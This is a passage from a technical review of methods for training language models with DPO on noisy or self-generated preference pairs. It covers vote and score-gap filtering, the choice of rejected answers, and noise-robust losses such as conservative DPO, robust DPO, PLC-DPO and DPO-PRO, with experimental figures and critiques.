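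The last column extends the effective number of pairs to datasets that contain ties. A tie adds noise but no signal about correctness, so the squared signal divided by the noise becomes the number of pairs times the squared accuracy margin. This calculation correctly ranks a threshold of four votes first and three votes second. But it ranks the 700-pair set above the 6,700-pair set, even though the 700-pair set produced the worst model in the experiment.

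Chance could explain that mistake. The two models' scores differ by 0.68 points, or 34 of the 5,000 test problems, and Prasad and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. The one-point lead of four votes over three is also uncertain. The choice of test problems can't explain the 2.6-point drop between four votes and six, although some of it might come from random variation between training runs.

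The calculation also probably favours the smallest set. Prasad and colleagues used a loss that gave less weight to pairs with a narrow vote, which would have limited the damage from doubtful labels in the largest set. They also suspect that fewer than 700 pairs offered too little data and variety for a model with 8 billion parameters. Ten passes through that set take roughly 440 training steps, compared with about 4,200 for the largest set.

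The datasets may differ in their questions too. Two-thirds of the 1,800 pairs came from new problems that a model wrote in the style of MATH. The largest set has about as many pairs as MATH has training problems, so it may contain no new problems. The experiment is good evidence that some filtering beats none and that a filter can be too strict, but weak evidence for any particular threshold.

### Votes compared with a reward model

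Prasad and colleagues also compared voting with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, by checking both sets of labels against known answers. ArmoRM reversed more pairs on all three datasets, marking a wrong answer as chosen and a right one as rejected. Voting produced more pairs with equal votes, which their loss ignored.

This ability to abstain is an advantage of voting. A reward model almost always gives two answers different scores, even when it has no good basis for ranking them, so choosing the answers with the highest and lowest scores produces a pair for nearly every problem.

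The difference mattered most on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles unlike ArmoRM's training data. Voting ordered 12.3% more pairs correctly there than ArmoRM did. One cycle of training on ArmoRM's labels barely changed the share of puzzles solved, from 11.6% to 11.3%, while voting raised it to 17.0%. The voting run also had more pairs, about 2,400 compared with 1,000, because it included newly written puzzles.

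On MATH, where ArmoRM had trained on problems from the same source, the results were closer. After one cycle, the model trained on 6,400 pairs from ArmoRM scored 18.06%, slightly above the 17.36% from 1,800 pairs chosen by vote. The model trained on voted pairs was ahead only after the second cycle, with 19.72% against 18.08%. A larger set with more reversed labels can therefore do about as well as a smaller, cleaner one if the labeller is accurate enough on the subject.

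### Filtering by score gap

Open-ended answers have no final result to vote on, but a developer can keep only the pairs whose scores are far apart. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave an early example in *Direct Nash Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on all 63,000 pairs in a version of UltraFeedback, then trained it again on the 42,000 pairs whose scores differed by at least one point out of ten. The smaller set gave a win rate of 11.60% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.60% for the full set, despite fewer training steps.

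Rosset and colleagues concluded that fewer, better pairs beat a larger number of noisy ones, though the gap is only about 16 of the test's 805 questions. Because other models had written the answers, the result is about filtering in general and is not a test of self-generated pairs.

Their main method did use the model's own answers. In each cycle the model wrote five answers to a prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo scored these along with an answer it had written itself. A chosen answer needed at least five points out of six, and the rejected answer usually had to score at least two points lower.

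Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt this method and tried required gaps from one point to five. The length-corrected win rate varied by at most 2.4 points. In separate runs, removing the stronger model's answers, or removing pairs carried over from earlier cycles, lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. The size of the gap seems to matter less than either of those removals. But Tsai and colleagues ran each setting only once, and a stricter gap also changed the number of pairs, so a benefit from cleaner labels could have cancelled the loss from having less data.

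*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of quality from that of quantity by keeping the datasets the same size. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs that mixed its own answers with those of other open models, all scored from 0 to 9 by a larger model. Training worked best when the two answers' scores differed by two or three points. The model's average across several benchmarks was then 1.29 points higher than with a one-point gap, and 5.42 points higher than with a gap of four or more.

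A one-point gap may be no larger than the judge's error, so small gaps probably bring more wrong labels. This doesn't explain the poor result for large gaps, where the labels should be most reliable. He, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the comparison becomes too easy. A model learns little from comparing a good answer with an obviously bad one if it would rarely have written the bad one.

The quality of the chosen answer had an even larger effect. With the distribution of gaps held constant, pairs whose chosen answer scored at least eight beat pairs whose chosen answer scored six or less by 9.35 points. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise finds that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and much less on that of the rejected ones. This matters for anyone who collects corrections, because a revision that turns a terrible answer into a mediocre one produces a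 correctly labelled pair that still trains the model to favour a mediocre answer.

When He, Zhang and colleagues added their rules one at a time, with 14,000 pairs at every step, the average score rose from 40.37 to 45.68. A simpler way of scoring answers contributed 1.78 points of this, the rule on high scores 1.36, and the rule on gaps only 0.45. Since the number of pairs never changed, these gains came from better selection alone, but the test doesn't show how many pairs it is worth giving up to get them.

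### Pairing the best answer with the worst

If a clear contrast is useful, a developer might sample many answers to each prompt and pair the best with the worst. Each prompt still yields one pair, but the gap between the two answers grows with the number of samples. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Finding the Sweet Spot* with four models, using a reward model as the judge. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0 were as follows.

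| Answers sampled per prompt | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31.86% |
| 5 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 42.98% |
| 400 | 42.01% |

The first few extra samples helped enormously. After about 20, further samples made the result worse, although the training loss kept falling.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues treated the scores for each prompt as normally distributed and picked answers at fixed numbers of standard deviations from the mean. With 400 samples per prompt, they always used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and varied which answer they rejected.

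| Rejected answer | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| lowest score | 42.01% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.09% |
| 1 below | 48.27% |
| at the mean | 48.21% |
| 1 above | 42.32% |
| 2 above | 28.42% |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise using the answer two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one, but the results are nearly flat from there up to the mean. The developer mainly has to avoid rejected answers from either extreme. The worst of 400 answers is an outlier that the model would almost never produce, and an answer far above the mean is nearly as good as the chosen one.

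Their remedy is to reject the worst of five randomly picked answers and choose the best of all the answers. The worst of five lies, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean of a normal distribution, in the flat region. With this rule, win rates rose for all four models as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight fall at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Taking the best of 400 answers raised that model's win rate from 45.23% to about 49%, but required 80 times as many samples. An earlier group reported 48.2% for the same model with five samples and the ordinary best-and-worst rule, so some of the gain may depend on training details.

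Xiao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the decline occurs because the DPO loss flattens out when the two rewards are far apart. They derive this by putting the reward model's scores into the loss, but the DPO margin doesn't contain those scores. The argument therefore holds only if the policy also learns quickly to tell apart answers with very different rewards, which the low training loss suggests it does.

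The quality of correction pairs depends on more than label accuracy. A filter that keeps the pairs with the most certain labels tends to favour extreme contrasts, which may teach the model less than a draft and a revision that differ in one important step.

### Filters for mathematics

In mathematics, a developer with known answers can remove wrong labels directly, which leaves fewer for a more elaborate filter to catch. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, compared four ways of choosing pairs from eight attempts at each MATH training problem. The simplest picked one right and one wrong answer at random. Two others chose answers with the highest and lowest reward model scores, one scoring the whole solution and the other its weakest step. The fourth also scored individual steps, and it added high-scoring wrong answers as rejected answers to keep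 the model from learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

They call this "coarse filtering", because they had trained the reward models on only tens of thousands of examples. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests after one cycle of DPO.

| Filter | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 56.7% | 49.0% | 25.4% |
| known answers | 63.0% | 53.7% | 25.7% |
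| whole-solution scores | 62.2% | 54.1% | 25.4% |
| step scores | 62.8% | 53.9% | 26.4% |
| step scores plus high-scoring wrong answers | 64.0% | 53.9% | 26.5% |

For each model, the four filters gave results within two points of one another. The choice of model mattered far more. Every filter improved the larger Qwen model by at least 5.5 points, while none improved the Llama model by more than 1.1. Better filtering can't help much if the model gains little from DPO. Filtering still mattered, though, because when Tu and colleagues deliberately reversed a growing share of labels, accuracy held up when few were reversed and then dropped sharply.

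In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of pairs by changing how many times a model attempted each problem. A program checked the final answers against known ones, and a problem yielded a pair once the model had answered it both correctly and incorrectly. More attempts therefore added harder problems, which the model solved only occasionally. The accuracies below are averages over five mathematics tests, with the spread where Rao and colleagues report one.

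| Attempts per problem | Llama-3.1-8B, pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, pairs | Qwen3-4B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,246 | 21.7 ± 0.5% | 3,479 | 56.7 ± 0.2% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 9,692 | 21.1 ± 0.8% | 5,127 | 57.5 ± 0.4% | 21.3% |
| 8 | 13,224 | 20.6 ± 0.5% | 8,403 | 57.3 ± 0.4% | 21.4% |
| 16 | 16,241 | 20.7 ± 0.3% | 8,964 | 57.8 ± 0.3% | 21.4% |

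Extra pairs did little for any of the three models. Tripling the number of pairs lowered the Llama model's accuracy by a point, while a similar increase raised Qwen3-4B's by about a point. Qwen3-8B's accuracy hardly changed. Collecting the extra pairs also took more answers per pair. With 40,000 problems per cycle, the Llama model wrote about 15 answers for every usable pair at two attempts per problem and about 39 at sixteen.

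Rao and colleagues blame lucky guesses for the decline, and they have some evidence. Among solutions that the program had accepted, human experts judged 28% to be false positives when the problem needed two attempts to yield a pair, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models that checked the solutions caught far fewer false positives, at most 24.4% even in the hardest group, so a developer who filtered with such a model would miss many of them.

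But the last column of the table casts doubt on this explanation. When Rao and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs in every case, accuracy was almost the same with two attempts as with sixteen. (Their text describes a fall at sixteen that their figures don't show.) If lucky guesses had made the pairs much worse on average, the sets from more attempts should have led to lower accuracy even at equal size. The Llama model's decline may have come more from the larger datasets moving it further from the reference model, a shift Rao and colleagues also measured.

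Their own method, PACE, gets its extra pairs from corrections. The model makes two attempts at a problem. If both fail, it receives one failed attempt and the known answer, and writes a corrected solution. To filter these corrections, PACE removes the final answer and has the model finish from the reasoning alone. PACE keeps the correction only if the model reaches the known answer again, and pairs it with the failed attempt.

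With 6,197 pairs, PACE brought the Llama model to 22.2%, slightly above every set in the table. Without the filter, the model reached 21.0%. This is unusually direct evidence for filtering correction pairs, but the gain is small, and the model could see the right answer while correcting. Revisions made without seeing the answer would need a different check.

### What filters cost

The first drawback is the loss of hard questions. In Prasad and colleagues' study, a threshold of half the votes kept most of the grade-school training problems but only about 600 of the 6,700 from MATH. Using known answers instead, they could make pairs from about 2,700 of those 6,700. The threshold therefore discarded many problems that the model could sometimes solve, which are the ones it had the most to learn from.

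Writing new problems restored the number of pairs but not necessarily their difficulty, because each new problem had to pass the same vote. The ZebraLogic results are consistent with this: over two cycles, the share of puzzles the model solved rose from 40.0% to 58.2% for easy puzzles, but only from 0.4% to 2.5% for hard ones. Hard puzzles may be difficult to improve on with any training data, so the filter is probably only part of the reason.

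*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects for difficulty instead. It ranks pairs by the DPO margin, which is the gap between the rewards that a DPO-trained model implies for the two answers. Reward models trained on a selected tenth of the data beat those trained on all of it in more than two-thirds of the cases tested. This approach would be risky with self-generated labels, because pairs labeled backwards also look difficult, so the selection could collect the mistakes that a developer wants to remove.

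Filtering can also reduce variety, and taking more pairs from the surviving questions doesn't restore it. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a small example from sonnet writing. A set of 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, which repeated the same prompts with slightly different rejected answers, brought no improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Sets of 97 and 65 pairs without that repetition brought tiny gains of 0.19 and 0.28 points on a measure of text similarity.

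A filter can even create a new pattern in the pairs. In one of He, Zhang and colleagues' tests, half of the answers came from the model in training and half from other models. Scores averaged 29.39 when either source could supply the chosen answer. They fell to 23.37 when the model's own answers were always chosen, and to 15.88 when they were always rejected, probably because the model could learn to recognise the source instead of the quality. The position rule carries a similar risk. If a filter removes doubtful pairs but always keeps the revision as the chosen answer, the model can still learn to recognise revisions instead of quality.

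The third drawback is having too little data. In Self-Correction Learning's data-size test, extra pairs improved results when label accuracy stayed the same, so a filter that discards good pairs loses some of that gain. A fixed rule can also accept fewer pairs as the model improves. Rosset and colleagues tried a version of their method that accepted a pair only if GPT-4 Turbo's answer beat the model's own. It produced 42,400 pairs from the starting model, 17,500 after one cycle and 9,900 after two, because the model lost fewer comparisons. After three cycles, the model's win rate was 19.21%, compared with 24.97% for the version that also accepted pairs in which the model's own answer won.

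Rao and colleagues saw an extreme case when they replaced the known answers to a fifth of their problems with "0". The model matched a false answer in 4.3% of cases with two attempts per problem, and in 28.1% with sixteen. Yet after four cycles, the model trained on the cleaner two-attempt pairs was less accurate, at 12.7% against 19.1%. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of useful pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because two attempts gave only about 500 more pairs when all the known answers were correct, and the model then did well.

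Prasad and colleagues chose a threshold of half the votes by checking accuracy on about 800 held-out problems with known answers, so even their method for unlabelled data needed some labels. Without those labels, a developer could easily have chosen a threshold of six votes, which gave the cleanest pairs in the table but almost no improvement.

A filter based on the model's own agreement removes random errors more readily than systematic ones. If the model repeats a misreading in seven of eight attempts, the resulting pair passes even the strictest of Prasad and colleagues' thresholds. Raising the threshold would remove many pairs with lower agreement before it removed this one. The remaining dataset would have fewer wrong labels overall, but a larger share of them would come from mistakes the model makes consistently.

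## Training losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer can keep doubtful pairs and change the loss so that they count for less. This keeps some of the hard questions that a filter would remove. The simplest modified losses need only an estimate of the overall flip rate, while others use a separate estimate of how reliable each pair is.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss for a pair with margin $m$. Reversing the label turns this into $\ell(-m)$. Conservative DPO mixes the two in proportion to the flip rate $\varepsilon$:

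$$\ell_{\text{cons}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

Conservative DPO is a form of label smoothing, which replaces a training target of 100% certainty with something lower. The loss is smallest where $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$, so at a flip rate of 20%, raising any pair's margin above 1.39 increases the loss. Standard DPO has no such limit once the model memorises individual labels. Conservative DPO limits how far memorisation can raise a margin, but it doesn't correct for the noise. The backwards pairs still lower the shared margin, and the smoothing lowers it further, to 0.75.

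Robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If labels flip at random at the rate $\varepsilon$, this equals the clean loss on average. To prove it, let $m$ be the margin in favour of the truly better answer. The label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, which gives a loss of $\ell_{\text{rob}}(m)$, and backwards with probability $\varepsilon$, which gives $\ell_{\text{rob}}(-m)$. The average is

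$$\begin{aligned}
&(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(-m)\\
&= \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2\ell(m) - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon^2\ell(m)}{1-2\varepsilon}\\
&= \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m).
\end{aligned}$$

The next table compares the losses at a flip rate of 20% for a model that already favours the better answer by a margin of 2. The sign shows whether the loss pushes the margin up (positive) or down (negative).

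| Loss | Push from a correct pair | Push from a backwards pair | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | −0.88 | −0.08 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.08 | −0.68 | −0.20 |
| Robust DPO | 0.45 | −1.21 | 0.12 |
| DPO with perfect labels | 0.12 | none | 0.12 |

Robust DPO reproduces the average push of perfect labels, but its individual pushes are much larger, which makes training noisier. Since $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$, reversing one label changes the robust loss by $m/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Random flips therefore give a pair's loss a variance of

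$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,m^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

For a margin of 1, this is 0.44 at a flip rate of 20%, 1.3 at 30%, 6 at 40% and about 25 at 45%. At 50% the formula divides by zero, which is appropriate because the labels then carry no information.

The correction doesn't make the data more informative either. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, robust DPO is DPO with each pair's gradient multiplied by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. This scales the signal and the noise equally, so the effective number of pairs stays the same. Robust DPO also doesn't protect against memorisation. A pair's loss falls without limit as its margin grows, so a model that learns pairs separately can always lower its loss by fitting the mislabelled ones more closely.

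In experiments, robust DPO has consistently helped when labels flip at random, but results for conservative DPO conflict. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 30% of labels flipped. With a GPT model as judge, the win rate was 56.8% for DPO, 60.5% for conservative DPO and 62.1% for robust DPO. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, used a Llama 2 model of the same size, and conservative DPO did worse than standard DPO on both tasks at every flip rate they tried. They made only one pass through the data, and a model memorises little in one pass, so conservative DPO's label smoothing may have done more harm than good.

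### Weighting by votes

Weighting pairs by reliability is another option. As the calculation for correction rounds showed, the ideal weight for a group of pairs is proportional to one minus twice its flip rate. A developer without an answer key can't measure this for each pair, but in Self-Consistency Preference Optimization, Prasad and colleagues use the difference in votes as a substitute:

$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}.$$

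If five of eight attempts end in the chosen result and one in the rejected result, the weight is 0.5. If equal numbers end in each, the weight is zero. The weight multiplies both the DPO loss and a second term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

Prasad and colleagues tested the weights by training Llama-3 8B on the same preference data with and without them. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on MATH, a harder set. The last two columns give the accuracy of the trained model's most common answer out of eight attempts at each question.

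| Test and retraining cycle | One answer, equal weights | One answer, vote weights | Eight answers, equal weights | Eight answers, vote weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, cycle 1 | 58.53% | 61.03% | 69.07% | 71.49% |
| GSM8K, cycle 2 | 62.62% | 63.91% | 69.90% | 71.11% |
| MATH, cycle 1 | 15.92% | 17.36% | 25.34% | 25.70% |
| MATH, cycle 2 | 18.74% | 19.72% | 25.58% | 24.58% |

Weighting helped in seven of the eight comparisons. Prasad and colleagues say it helped in all eight, but their figures show a one-point loss on MATH in the last. The gains are modest, and each comes from a single pair of runs. They are still encouraging, because the vote threshold had removed the least reliable pairs before the weights were applied. Vote shares correlated with accuracy at about 0.8 on the test questions, so votes were a reasonable guide to reliability on these tasks.

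The weights also make it easy to combine checked and unchecked pairs. Prasad and colleagues gave pairs with known answers a weight of 1 and weighted the rest by votes. After two cycles, training on this mixture gave 66.64% on GSM8K, compared with 64.29% for training on pairs with known answers alone. On MATH the results were nearly equal, at 20.48% and 20.32%. The mixture included newly written problems, so the extra data explains at least part of the gain.

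### Smoothing the least certain labels

A developer can't count votes on open-ended answers, but can use the model's own DPO margin to estimate how doubtful a label is. In Spread Preference Annotation, the model labels a pair by comparing the rewards that its probabilities imply for the two answers. During training, Kim, Lee and colleagues apply the conservative loss, with a smoothing rate of 0.1, only to the 10% of pairs where the model is least confident in the assigned label.

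The model that checks the labels starts as a copy of the model that assigned them, so it will tend to agree with them. To reduce this problem, Kim, Lee and colleagues check the labels with an extrapolated model. They take the change in the model's raw outputs since training began and extend it by a half in the first cycle, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. The result approximates a model trained under a weaker penalty for moving away from its starting point.

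Smoothing alone raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 14.41% to 14.70%, and the extrapolated check raised it to 15.39%. Both gains are small compared with the variation in a separate test, where three different samples of starting data gave win rates from 13.77% to 16.38%. One would expect small gains from such a light correction, since a smoothing rate of 0.1 on a tenth of the pairs amounts to assuming that 1% of all labels are wrong. The extrapolated model also comes from the same two models as before, so the check will usually miss any mistake they share.

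### Reversing labels during training

PLC-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues tested on datasets with added ties, goes further and can reverse a label. It treats each pair as a mixture of three possibilities, which are that the label is correct ("clean"), backwards ("flip") or meaningless ("tie"). At each training step, it compares the pair's margin with a running average over recent pairs and divides the difference by their standard deviation. The result, $z$, sets the weights of the three possibilities:

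$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto p_c\,e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto p_f\,e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto p_t\,e^{-|z|/\tau_2}.$$

Here $p_c$, $p_f$ and $p_t$ are starting weights, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how sharply the weights respond to the margin. The corrected loss is

$$q_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(m) + q_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-m) + q_{\text{tie}}\log\!\big(1+e^{|m|}\big),$$

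where the last term is smallest at a margin of zero and so discourages any preference. Training begins with ordinary DPO and gradually mixes in the corrected loss, mostly for pairs where one of the three weights clearly dominates.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. A reward model judged these comparisons. When Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge a sample of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers, PLC-DPO's win rate was 56.8% instead of 61.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and 61.3% instead of 76.9% on Vicuna, which has only 80 questions.

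They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and four benchmarks.

| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| full method | 59.0% |
| no tie term | 57.6% |
| lower weights for doubtful pairs, but no reversal or tie term | 53.4% |
| no reversal | 51.6% |
| no delay and no confidence requirement | 48.9% |

Most of the benefit came from reversing labels, but only when the method waited until the margins were informative. Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for waiting. Early in training, the model can't yet separate good answers from bad ones, so lowering the weight of a pair removes more correct signal than noise. When labels are flipped at random, their condition for a benefit is that the flip rate exceeds the model's average doubt about correctly labelled pairs, and this doubt starts at 50%.

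Any method that corrects labels with the model's own preferences may confirm that model's mistakes. Cho and colleagues tested for this by flipping 20% of the labels. The average flip weight was 0.473 for the reversed pairs and 0.197 for the others. A randomly chosen reversed pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unreversed pair about 73% of the time. Extending the opening stage of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training left the 73% figure unchanged and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%, so early mistakes don't seem to have become entrenched. On 8,000 pairs with unmodified labels, the flip weight also predicted fairly well where a separate reward model would disagree with the label.

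These tests are useful, but they show that the detection is imprecise. Unmodified pairs outnumbered reversed ones four to one, so they received about 62% of all the flip weight. Some of their labels were probably wrong to begin with, but wrong labels are unlikely to account for most of that weight. The separate reward model was also the main judge of the trained models, so the two pieces of evidence aren't fully independent. Above all, Cho and colleagues reversed labels that came from outside the model. They acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the model and its reference share systematic errors, which is the usual situation with self-generated pairs.

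### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model against the least favourable data within some distance of the data the developer has. Kim, Verma and colleagues apply this idea to the labels alone in a method called DPO-PRO. It needs an estimated probability $q$ that the chosen answer is better, for example the share of repeated judgements that favour it. The true probability $p$ may then lie anywhere within

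$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho,$$

where $\rho$ sets how much error to allow for. The worst case is always at one end of this range, so it has a simple formula. When the model favours the chosen answer, the worst case is $q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1 and 80% of the judgements favour the chosen answer. DPO-PRO trains as if the probability were 0.67 instead of 0.8, and the best margin falls from 1.39 to 0.72. If only 55% favour it, the range of probabilities includes 0.5 and the best margin is zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The method therefore reduces the influence of close calls. If the judgements are unanimous, $q$ is 1, the range shrinks to a point, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. It also becomes ordinary DPO with the position rule, which provides a label but no probability.

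In the main experiment, Kim, Verma and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback. With a reward model as the judge, DPO-PRO had a higher win rate than DPO with no added noise (32.6% to 29.8%) and with 60% of the preferences flipped (24.1% to 21.8%). With 30% flipped, DPO had a win rate of 28.2% and DPO-PRO at most 27.8%, although they write that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level. At 60%, most of the labels are wrong, so a method that learns less from them has a built-in advantage.

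### Learning the weights

Qu and colleagues train a small neural network to choose each pair's weight. Its inputs are the difference between the rewards the model implies for the two answers, which is the DPO margin, and their sum. The network has no correct labels to learn from, so it learns from consistency:

1. Weight a batch of pairs and make a trial update to the language model.
2. Rephrase some questions by translating them into Chinese and back.
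3. Check whether the updated model prefers the same answer for both wordings, using only pairs where its preference is fairly confident.
4. Adjust the network to make the preferences more consistent, then update the language model with the new weights.

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on dialogue (HH). GPT-5.1 compared 800 answers from each model with those of standard DPO. In the table, a score of 1 means as many wins as losses, and 2 would mean winning every time. Dr.DPO is an earlier distributionally robust method that gives less weight to pairs with a high loss.

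| Method | TL;DR, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | HH, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Robust DPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr.DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Learned weights | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

Learned weights scored highest in every column, but their lead over Dr.DPO was clearly larger than chance in only two, TL;DR at 40% and HH at 30%. A much simpler rule, which sets the weight to $\sigma(m)$, matched the learned weights' score of 1.53 on TL;DR at 30% but did noticeably worse at 40%.

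The network separated good labels from bad ones best when that separation was least needed. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for untouched pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On HH with 40% flipped, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

### When standard DPO does better

A modified loss can do harm when the labels are already good, because a correctly labelled pair that is hard for the model looks much like one whose labels are reversed. Cho and colleagues compared several methods with standard DPO on two fairly clean public datasets, then flipped 30% of the labels and repeated the comparison. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the same labels, averaged over three benchmarks.

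| Method | Nectar, original labels | Nectar, 30% flipped | ORPO-mix, original labels | ORPO-mix, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 50.0% | 72.3% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Dr.DPO | 46.2% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| Noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering | 25.9% | 69.3% | 50.3% | 68.7% |

On the original Nectar labels, DPO beat every alternative except PLC-DPO, which matched it. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the method in the last row lost about three-quarters of its comparisons, even though it did extremely well on the noisy version of the same data. Conservative DPO had a similar weakness on the unflipped UltraFeedback labels, where it won fewer than half of its comparisons with DPO in 18 of 21 tests.

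Kim, Verma and colleagues found a large gap on a more specialised task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write scoring rules for a simulated health programme that decides which mothers to phone. Without added noise, DPO's win rate was 55.0%, compared with 40.0% for Dr.DPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. With 30% of the preferences flipped, the order reversed, with DPO at 45.0%, Dr.DPO at 54.8% and DPO-PRO at 63.9%. DPO-PRO improved by almost 30 points with noisier training data, which is strange, so these figures may contain a lot of random variation.

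A developer therefore needs some idea of the flip rate even to decide whether to replace standard DPO.

### Applying these losses to self-generated pairs

For self-generated pairs, the flip rate is usually unknown. If the developer assumes a rate of $\hat\varepsilon$ and the true one is $\varepsilon$, the average robust loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + (\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon)\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

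An estimated flip rate of 20% still helps when the true rate is 30%, since it raises the cap on the margin from 0.85 to 1.61. If the true rate is only 10%, the same estimate overcorrects and removes the cap. The estimate does the most damage when most labels are backwards. For InternLM-XComposer-2-7B on ScienceQA, where the position rule's flip rate was 89%, it would push the model towards the wrong answers without limit. With the correct estimate of 89%, the formula reverses the labels and recovers the clean loss.

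Checking a sample of pairs against known answers gives a rough estimate of the flip rate. If 20 of 100 decisive pairs are backwards, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. The rate can also change between correction rounds, so one estimate isn't enough for all of them. In the worked example, the flip rate of new pairs rose from 18% to 41% over four rounds.

Systematic errors are harder to handle, because even the correct average flip rate can be misleading. In the earlier example about successive percentages, the flip rate was 13.5% overall but 90% on the percentage questions. Suppose the developer knows the overall rate exactly, and the model learns a separate margin for each group.

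| Loss | Margin on the percentage questions | Margin on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −2.20 | 2.94 |
| Conservative DPO | −1.34 | 1.58 |
| Robust DPO | falls without limit | grows without limit |

Conservative DPO weakens both the mistake and the correct preferences. Robust DPO makes the mistake worse than standard DPO does, because the assumed rate of wrong labels, 13.5%, is far too low for the percentage questions.

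Methods that judge each pair separately can fail here too. Vote weighting gives a high weight to any mistake that the model makes consistently. The consistency test in Qu and colleagues' method also rewards a mistake that the model makes under both wordings. In PLC-DPO, once the model firmly favours the wrong answer on the percentage questions, the few correct labels on those questions look backwards, and the method may reverse them.

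Direct evidence on such errors is scarce. Zhu and colleagues compared labels flipped at random with labels flipped more often when the two answers were close in quality. With the second kind of flip, the win rate of their own method, which adjusts the weight of individual words or word fragments, fell from 65.9% to 62.5%, and that of Dr.DPO fell from 61.8% to 58.5%. Standard DPO stayed at about 53%, so both methods kept a smaller lead. This is a mild test, because a model's repeated misreadings can also affect questions where one answer is clearly better. Ye and colleagues' experiment with a weak classifier comes closer to that situation, and there three modified losses did not keep DPO from failing.

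A developer who knows the correct answers to some questions can do better by estimating the flip rate separately for each topic and correction round. With a rate of 90% for the percentage questions and 5% for the rest, robust DPO would recover the clean loss in both groups. But the developer has to know which questions belong together, and each group needs enough checked pairs for a usable estimate.

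## Choosing how many rounds and retraining cycles to run

A developer who trains a model on its own corrections has to decide how many times the model revises each answer and how many times to retrain it and collect new pairs. Some published methods fix the number of revisions in advance, and others let a judge decide when to stop revising each answer.

### Three revisions for every answer

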